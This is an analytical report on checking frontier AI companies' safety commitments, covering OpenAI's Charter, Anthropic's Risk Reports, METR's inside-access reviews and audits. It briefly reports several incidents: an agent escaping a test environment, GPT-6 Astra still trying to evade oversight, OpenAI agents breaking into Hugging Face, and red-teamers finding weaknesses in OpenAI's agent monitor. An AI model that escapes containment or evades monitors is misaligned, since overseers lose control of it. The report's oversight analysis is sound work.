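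A watchdog can keep grading a company against the old text after the company has replaced it. If Anthropic would still have passed under the old rule, the public lost nothing from the revision. If it would have failed, the watchdog knows which failure the new wording permits and can ask whether Anthropic's stated reason for the change accounts for it.

Companies could make it easier to tell whether they are fixing a design flaw or escaping a requirement by having weaker promises take effect only after a fixed delay, say six months, and stronger ones at once. A company that has found a design flaw can usually wait, as Anthropic did for a year while it argued over version 3.0, but one trying to escape a requirement due next week can't. The delay would sometimes keep a bad rule in force for six months, which is a long time in this field, but the company could publish its objection on the first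 day and let readers judge it before the company benefited from the change.

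## Company charters and AI constitutions

Outsiders can check whether a company follows its safety framework because the framework lists tests, thresholds and safeguards. Charters and AI constitutions mostly state purposes and values. In its Charter, for example, OpenAI promises to avoid "enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity", but no test could settle whether it has kept that promise. A few promises in these documents are specific enough to compare with what the companies have done.

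### The clauses of OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, a year before it set up a commercial subsidiary. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company says it would consider the mission fulfilled if it helped someone else achieve this. The Charter groups OpenAI's commitments under four headings.

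OpenAI writes under "Broadly distributed benefits" that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity and that it will always act to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise that duty. The promise about conflicts is easier to check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by staff of two advocacy groups, points out that both directors who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to minimise conflicts, though it doesn't show that either director has put business first.

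In the "Technical leadership" section of its charter, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It has kept to this. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reports that OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Anthropic.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter, under "Cooperative orientation", to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research, but said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce such publishing. OpenAI is far more secretive about its models today, but that caveat makes it hard to call this a breach.

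The remaining heading, "Long-term safety", contains a promise to do safety research, which any company with a safety team can keep, and the most unusual promise in the document.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI commits to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, and to start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

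In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later presented this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as among the ways it kept its incentives sound. OpenAI has since removed the cap.

The two-year condition may already be met. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI gives itself a 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI within 18 months and a rival is six months behind, the rival has a 60 per cent chance within two years, which meets the condition even though OpenAI is ahead.

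Whether OpenAI would have to act depends on the words "before we do". On a narrow reading, the rival must get close before OpenAI does, so OpenAI owes nothing as long as it can say that it leads. On a broader reading, OpenAI must act if the rival is close and OpenAI hasn't finished. OpenAI's stated reason for the clause favours the broader reading. It feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", which two evenly matched companies can produce just as easily. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to think such a race is near. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

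OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the Charter has no test for either. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it came first in both SaferAI's grading and the AI Safety Index. But its index grade was only a C+, so OpenAI could argue that no company is safety-conscious enough to qualify for its help. The clause is also written for a single leading project and has no rule for which company to assist if three are close.

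Antitrust law could also be an obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. A deal in which OpenAI left the race to help a competitor would probably attract a similar suit.

The clause can therefore be met on one fair reading and unmet on another, and nobody has been appointed to decide which reading applies. OpenAI has given little sign of how it reads the clause or whether it still stands by it. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company and omitted the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes further than the text. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other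 AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, and the Charter was still online in September with the clause intact. He also promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so OpenAI has broken that promise if it has quietly given up the clause.

### The Charter's standing after the restructuring

The Charter used to have some legal force inside the company. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the old operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm, which gave the mission and the Charter's principles precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

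In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured about twenty commitments in return for not objecting.

The two states describe the Charter's role a little differently. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company is to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use. Anyone can check whether the Charter is published, and when Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments in September 2026, it marked this one "compliant" because the Charter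 was still on the website. It confirmed only four others, and presumed compliance with eight more for which there was little or no public evidence.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The California agreement gives the state some leverage over OpenAI, since neither side can end it alone and a San Francisco court hears disputes. But it refers to the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI posts there later. The agreement also requires OpenAI to give the state 21 days' notice before changing the mission in its certificate of incorporation, but not before changing the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI could perhaps delete the promise without warning. Doing so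 would be risky, because a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions".

OpenAI has revised its shorter statements of purpose more freely than its Charter. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company eventually dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The Charter still contains the phrase "safe and beneficial AGI".

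The strongest rule to survive OpenAI's restructuring applies only to safety and security issues. On those issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If the charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival and help it instead counts as a safety issue, directors could not refuse because it would cost investors money. The commitment appears under "Long-term safety", which suggests that it does count, but OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety issue.

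The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee has any dedicated staff.

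The committee's independence is also limited, because nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board. California required a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and in September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now serve it alone.

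### From one company's promise to limits for everyone

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different way to avoid a dangerous race. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow.

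| | Charter (2018) | Proposal (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds back | OpenAI | Every leading developer |
| When | A careful rival is close to AGI | Models reach an agreed limit |
| Measure | Estimated chance of AGI within two years | Perplexity |
| What OpenAI then does | Stops competing and helps the rival | Shows adequate safeguards before going further |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named |
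| Penalty | None | None |

Pachocki had suggested the measure a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability p that it assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and calculate:

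perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5. Two companies could use perplexity to compare their models if they used the same text and counted words in the same way, but no one can make such a comparison with the term "value-aligned". However, later training or better tools can make a model better at hacking without improving its text prediction, so it could become more dangerous with no change in perplexity.

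The proposal addresses a weakness in the Charter, because shared limits would spread the burden of holding back instead of leaving it to one company. However, the limits do not oblige OpenAI to do anything until other developers agree, and Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. The Charter's promise is vague, but OpenAI could keep it by itself.

OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it unilaterally paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Agreeing on a pause with rivals in advance is legally harder. Amodei has written that coordinating the pace of AI would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman has said OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Stan, both remarks are now in the consumers' lawsuit.

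### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to protect its mission by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect directors. In 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares would let them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority of the board, as Anthropic passed set dates and funding milestones.

From the start, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the Trust could lose its authority if enough investors opposed it. Anthropic did not say at the time how large the supermajority had to be.

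The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments show that the mechanism works, but not whether the Trust would resist the company's managers, who had no obvious reason to object to either man. The Trust's newer role in approving some Risk Reports gives it a say in particular decisions. Anthropic has no known equivalent of Kolter's testimony about delayed models.

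On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit has more direct power, because its committee can stop a release, while Anthropic's trustees mainly choose the people who decide. The trustees are more separate from the company, because they don't sit on the board they help elect. Christiano, who has experience of both arrangements, was one of Anthropic's first trustees and left in 2024.

### Instructions to the model and promises by the company

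Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI has issued several versions of its Model Spec since 2024 and reorganised it in October 2026. Both documents mostly describe how a model should behave, and readers can test whether it does by talking to it. Both also contain scattered promises about the company's own conduct, and checking those requires different evidence.

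Frazier's *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Lawfare, 2026) quotes typical instructions from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Sensible readers could disagree about whether a given reply was caring or intrusive. OpenAI's red lines, which Frazier quotes as they stood before the October reorganisation, are firmer and rule out helping with acts of violence, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse or mass surveillance.

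The companies promise less about themselves. OpenAI says it is "continually refining and updating" its systems to bring them closer to the Model Spec, but it gives no date or target, so almost any effort would satisfy this promise. Anthropic says it will disclose in its system cards where Claude departs from the constitution. This promise is better because a researcher who finds a serious departure can check whether the card discloses it. The card could still omit departures that nobody outside the company has found.

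Anthropic also promises Claude that it will explain its reasoning, seek the model's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and keep the weights of released models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. Only Anthropic can verify most of this. Outsiders can't inspect its storage, and would probably learn of a deletion only from a leak or an admission.

Companies have a fairly good record on disclosure. According to Stan, OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT-6 Astra that the model still tries to evade oversight, an admission unlikely to help promote it. Frazier cites very low reported rates of misalignment for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but low rates in a company's own tests are weak evidence until outsiders check them.

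Promises about how other people use a model are harder to assess. The public rarely sees the contracts and conduct that would show whether a customer uses OpenAI's models for mass surveillance. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee, which has a duty to the mission, reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

Anthropic released its constitution under the same public-domain licence that METR uses for its template, and OpenAI did the same with the Model Spec in February 2025. No other leading developer appears to have adopted either text. Google DeepMind has separate "policy guidelines" for its Gemini app, which Frazier considers a more fragmented approach. In 2024 a team at Hugging Face used an earlier list of Anthropic's principles to train an open model, partly to show that other developers could use the method.

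Claude's constitution would be awkward for another company to copy whole, because much of it concerns Anthropic's own position, including why a company worried about AI builds it. The Model Spec's rules and worked examples would be easier to reuse. A company that copied either document would still have to train its model to follow it, which would cost more than copying the text.

### Testing models against their own documents

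*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of this kind. The researchers split the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into more than a hundred statements about behaviour. For each statement, an AI system wrote prompts to test whether a model follows it. The researchers gave the prompts to sixteen models from six developers, and other models judged the answers.

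The audit focused particularly on cases where a developer's own model is the judge. If OpenAI's judge finds that OpenAI's model didn't follow OpenAI's text, the company can't easily blame a hostile or ignorant grader. It found inconsistencies across the developers, with compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

That is a large gap for a test designed as a minimum. The judge may also miss failures if it misreads a rule in the same way as the model, since the same company trained both. But prompts written to probe a rule are harder than ordinary conversation, so the figure doesn't mean that models break their instructions in a fifth of everyday chats. The models date from 2025, and all the companies have since replaced them.

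Some failures come from the documents themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values it is supposed to respect. They gave these to twelve leading models and found over 70,000 cases in which the models' answers diverged sharply. Frequent violations of OpenAI's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as likely on requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another.

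A plausible explanation is that the Model Spec contains principles that conflict on such requests and doesn't specify which takes priority, so each model has learned its own compromise. The three AI judges in the study agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation. If careful readers can't agree on what a text requires, a low compliance score may be a fault in the writing as much as in the model. Fixing it would then require a clearer rule, which only the company can issue.

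### Who should write them

Frazier argues that companies should not make these choices alone. A small, unrepresentative group of employees writes documents that affect how AI models treat billions of people. The texts are a promising place for the public to intervene because laypeople can read them, they influence what models do, and companies can amend them. He objects most to how the companies handle conflicts between values. A constitution that lists good values but leaves the hard cases to undisclosed procedures "has settled little". The stress tests provide some support for this objection.

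He and twelve colleagues have formed a working group on the subject but have not yet proposed a procedure. Their agenda has four fields (values, authority, technical methods and enforcement), and they left the questions under each one blank for others to fill in. Some researchers they cite doubt that there is a single right set of values for the public to choose. On that view, a model should be able to represent a range of reasonable positions, and the public should decide which positions to rule out.

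Frazier also warns that opening the process could let politicians or organised groups capture a constitution to serve their own interests, and that publishing too much about how a company trains its model could help people undo that training. These are good reasons for careful procedures and some secrecy about training methods, but they don't obviously justify hiding how a company resolves a clash between, say, a user's wishes and a stranger's safety.

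Anthropic keeps final authority over Claude mainly because of its legal responsibility. It writes in the constitution that this authority comes from current laws and norms, which make it responsible for the model's training and oversight, and not from any special wisdom. A company that courts can hold liable for what its model does has good reason to control the model's instructions.

Both companies have experimented with public input but kept the final decision for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about how its models should behave and changed parts of the Model Spec afterwards.

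OpenAI has since set itself a higher standard. Altman wrote in April 2026 that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". A survey whose results the company may accept or ignore falls well short of that. OpenAI could move closer, without giving up legal responsibility, by publishing the proposals it receives and explaining which ones it rejects and why.

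## What reviewers with inside access have found

Many promises in a safety framework concern things that outsiders never see. A company may use a new model for its own research for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Staff need not publish their reasoning when they decide that a model falls short of a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international panel of experts, outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited. METR has done much of the published checking with inside access, mostly at Anthropic.

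### Levels of access

SaferAI and the Midas Project had only the published record, which offers the least access. Reviewers can learn more by questioning the company. Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one Anthropic employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

A reviewer who reads an unredacted report can judge whether the public version leaves out anything important. METR received drafts of both versions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its review of a later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined all five redactions. It thought that publishing any of the redacted text would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation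 about one redaction.

The reviewer still has to trust the facts in the report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, so they could test the reasoning but not the underlying data. That section of the *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

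Reviewers get the deepest access by working inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

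The terms of publication have varied as much as the access.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests | Could review and edit it, with METR signing off the final wording |
| Misalignment section of the August Risk Report, October 2026 | The internal report | Could veto publication or redact any part, and did neither |
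| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the best evidence |
| Terms announced in October 2026 | Employee-like access | No veto, but can redact within set categories and decides what falls into them |

The November assessment began in August, which may explain why Anthropic's right to redact was broader than the terms it had just announced. The new categories might have made little difference, since Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

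### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's staff write each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company also decides what to redact from the public version. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic aims to make few redactions and must disclose that each one exists. The policy lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as reasons to redact, but allows others.

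Anthropic must get an external review of a report only if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not tell whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its separate power to request a review of the August report.

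When a review is compulsory, the rules are fairly strong. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer receives a version with only legally necessary redactions within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must keep secrets but may otherwise publish any criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review. Jurkovic and colleagues had worse terms because Anthropic held a veto, which broke no rule since no review was due.

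It is unclear whether a review is due now. When Anthropic declared the threshold met in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. The policy requires a review when a *model* crosses the threshold, and Anthropic did not think its newest one had. The company could publish a heavily redacted report early next year and argue that none of its models requires a review. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the Trust could prevent it by requesting a review.

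Anthropic also promises that about once a year a third party will check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check comes closer than anything else in the policy to measuring the compliance gap directly. The reviewer looks only at procedure, so it might confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right people signed it, but not that its conclusions were sound. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result, and no result appears to be public.

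Complaints from staff may stay private too. Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets an update every quarter. If a complaint is well founded and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Outsiders therefore can't infer anything from the absence of published complaints.

### Two Risk Reports that METR faulted

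In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had not addressed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

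METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. In its updated review, METR (2026) adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave this out. Anthropic planned to correct the public report. METR published its reviews of both versions and told readers to rely on the first, so the criticism remained on record after the correction.

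The August report had a subtler fault, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows by comparing the public and private versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

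The public sentence was a fair summary of the central estimate, but it left out the company's doubt, which matters because the policy's threshold for AI progress is a factor of two. Anthropic says in the policy that it intends Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and the August report fell short on this point. The shortfall is modest, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, even though METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. But nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading published documents.

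### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its main findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

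Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Summaries tend to omit this range. AP (2026), for example, described the finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

The evidence readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports a figure of 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less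 tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the data from released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace more plausible, and recent internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Access to staff was less useful on this question. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and its results may not be informative.

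### Was the threshold already crossed?

Describing a report by her METR colleagues, Ajeya Cotra wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by Mowshowitz). Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its S-1, filed five days after the assessment, but relied on expected progress. The policy allows either approach.

METR's central figures do not quite establish the observed route. As the policy is most naturally read, Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it managed before such help. METR compared the present with an earlier average. Let *r* be the current pace relative to that average, and *a* the share of the speed-up that is due to AI. If the causes simply add up, then:

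pace without AI = 1 + (1 − a)(r − 1)

METR's index estimate gives r = 1.9, and METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that a is about 0.8. On those figures, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old average, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18), less than a doubling. With the same share due to AI, a doubling would require an r of about 2.7, which is within the range that would not have surprised METR but well above its central estimate. The comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier period may be even harder to pass, because METR's baseline includes a relatively slow stretch.

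The public numbers gave Anthropic some reason to base its announcement on expectations, but the redacted evidence could support the opposite conclusion. METR gave weight to that evidence, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret all of it.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An earlier review in March, which was less close to the company's research, had five redactions, and METR thought none of them mattered much to the public.

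Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. This reason is better than it would be in most industries, because if fast AI research is the danger, publishing details of how to speed it up could make things worse. But a company with no interest in safety would hide the same details from its rivals, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

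Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sets a standard that the November assessment largely fails to meet. She argues that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy good safety practices, scientists with less to gain from speed can join the argument, and readers can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although it withheld its prompts and code.

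Publishing research secrets in full may not be realistic. The nuclear industry's private inspectors seem to have worked well without publishing their grades, because people with power over the plants saw what they found. METR has no such backing, so it depends on persuading readers. Showing the redacted evidence to someone who could act on it would help even if the public never saw it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

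### Who picks the reviewers

Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer and voluntarily gave it inside access. EconoTimes reports that the company has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't refuse to be examined or remove passages from the findings.

METR is about as independent as a reviewer with inside access can be. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, and in August it reported in its *Updates* about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its verdict on the February report suggests it is willing to embarrass a company that gives it access. But it also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. It needs access and free computing from them, and it helped invent the kind of policy it is now reviewing, alongside Karnofsky,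 who has since joined Anthropic.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is a harder case. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, in which Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards from inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's policy warns against reviewers whose revenue depends "entirely" on AI companies. That would not exclude a firm as large as Accenture, but Accenture could still lose a good deal by displeasing Anthropic.

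The teams are also small. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks provide about 28 person-weeks. A nuclear inspection team of 20 spends 40 person-weeks at a single plant, not counting preparation, and its inspectors know what a safe plant looks like. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

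### Reviews at other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the company. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That is a better record on disclosure than the November assessment, though METR was assessing different risks.

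In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These exercises test whether a safeguard works, which outsiders cannot do by reading OpenAI's promise of continuous monitoring.

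METR names five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: the four above and Amazon. The list doesn't include any Chinese developer or xAI, which committed the clearest breach found from public documents. Companies that expect to look bad have little reason to invite reviewers, so findings about Anthropic probably don't represent the industry. Ranking companies only by their published faults would also get the order backwards, because Anthropic has let reviewers look for faults.

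### Audits by design and by force

None of METR's reviews is an audit of whether a company kept its promises. Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose such audits in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They sketch a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each of four questions: who should do the review, what information the reviewer should see, how to judge compliance and how much to publish. Anthropic's yearly check of procedures resembles the minimal kind. Homewood and colleagues also weigh the drawbacks, including the risk of leaks. METR has faced attacks of its own. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

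AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they verify continuously and can detect a company that is trying to deceive them. METR's work at Anthropic was deep but was not designed to detect deception, since it relied on records and interviews that the company agreed to provide.

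Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that investigators should first produce evidence about the risk itself. She is right about claims such as "risk is very low", but many promises are specific enough to check. An auditor with access could establish when Google assessed Deep Think, or whether OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, without settling any scientific question.

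A government can demand such records without a company's permission. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which could cover a company that tells customers it follows a safety policy when it doesn't.

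The FTC's lawyers, whom Anthropic does not choose, can therefore ask for what the company kept out of METR's report. But they are looking for violations of consumer law and might not ask whether a model was close to a threshold. What they collect normally stays confidential unless the agency brings a case. Companies may also be less than candid under subpoena. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas partly with blog posts.
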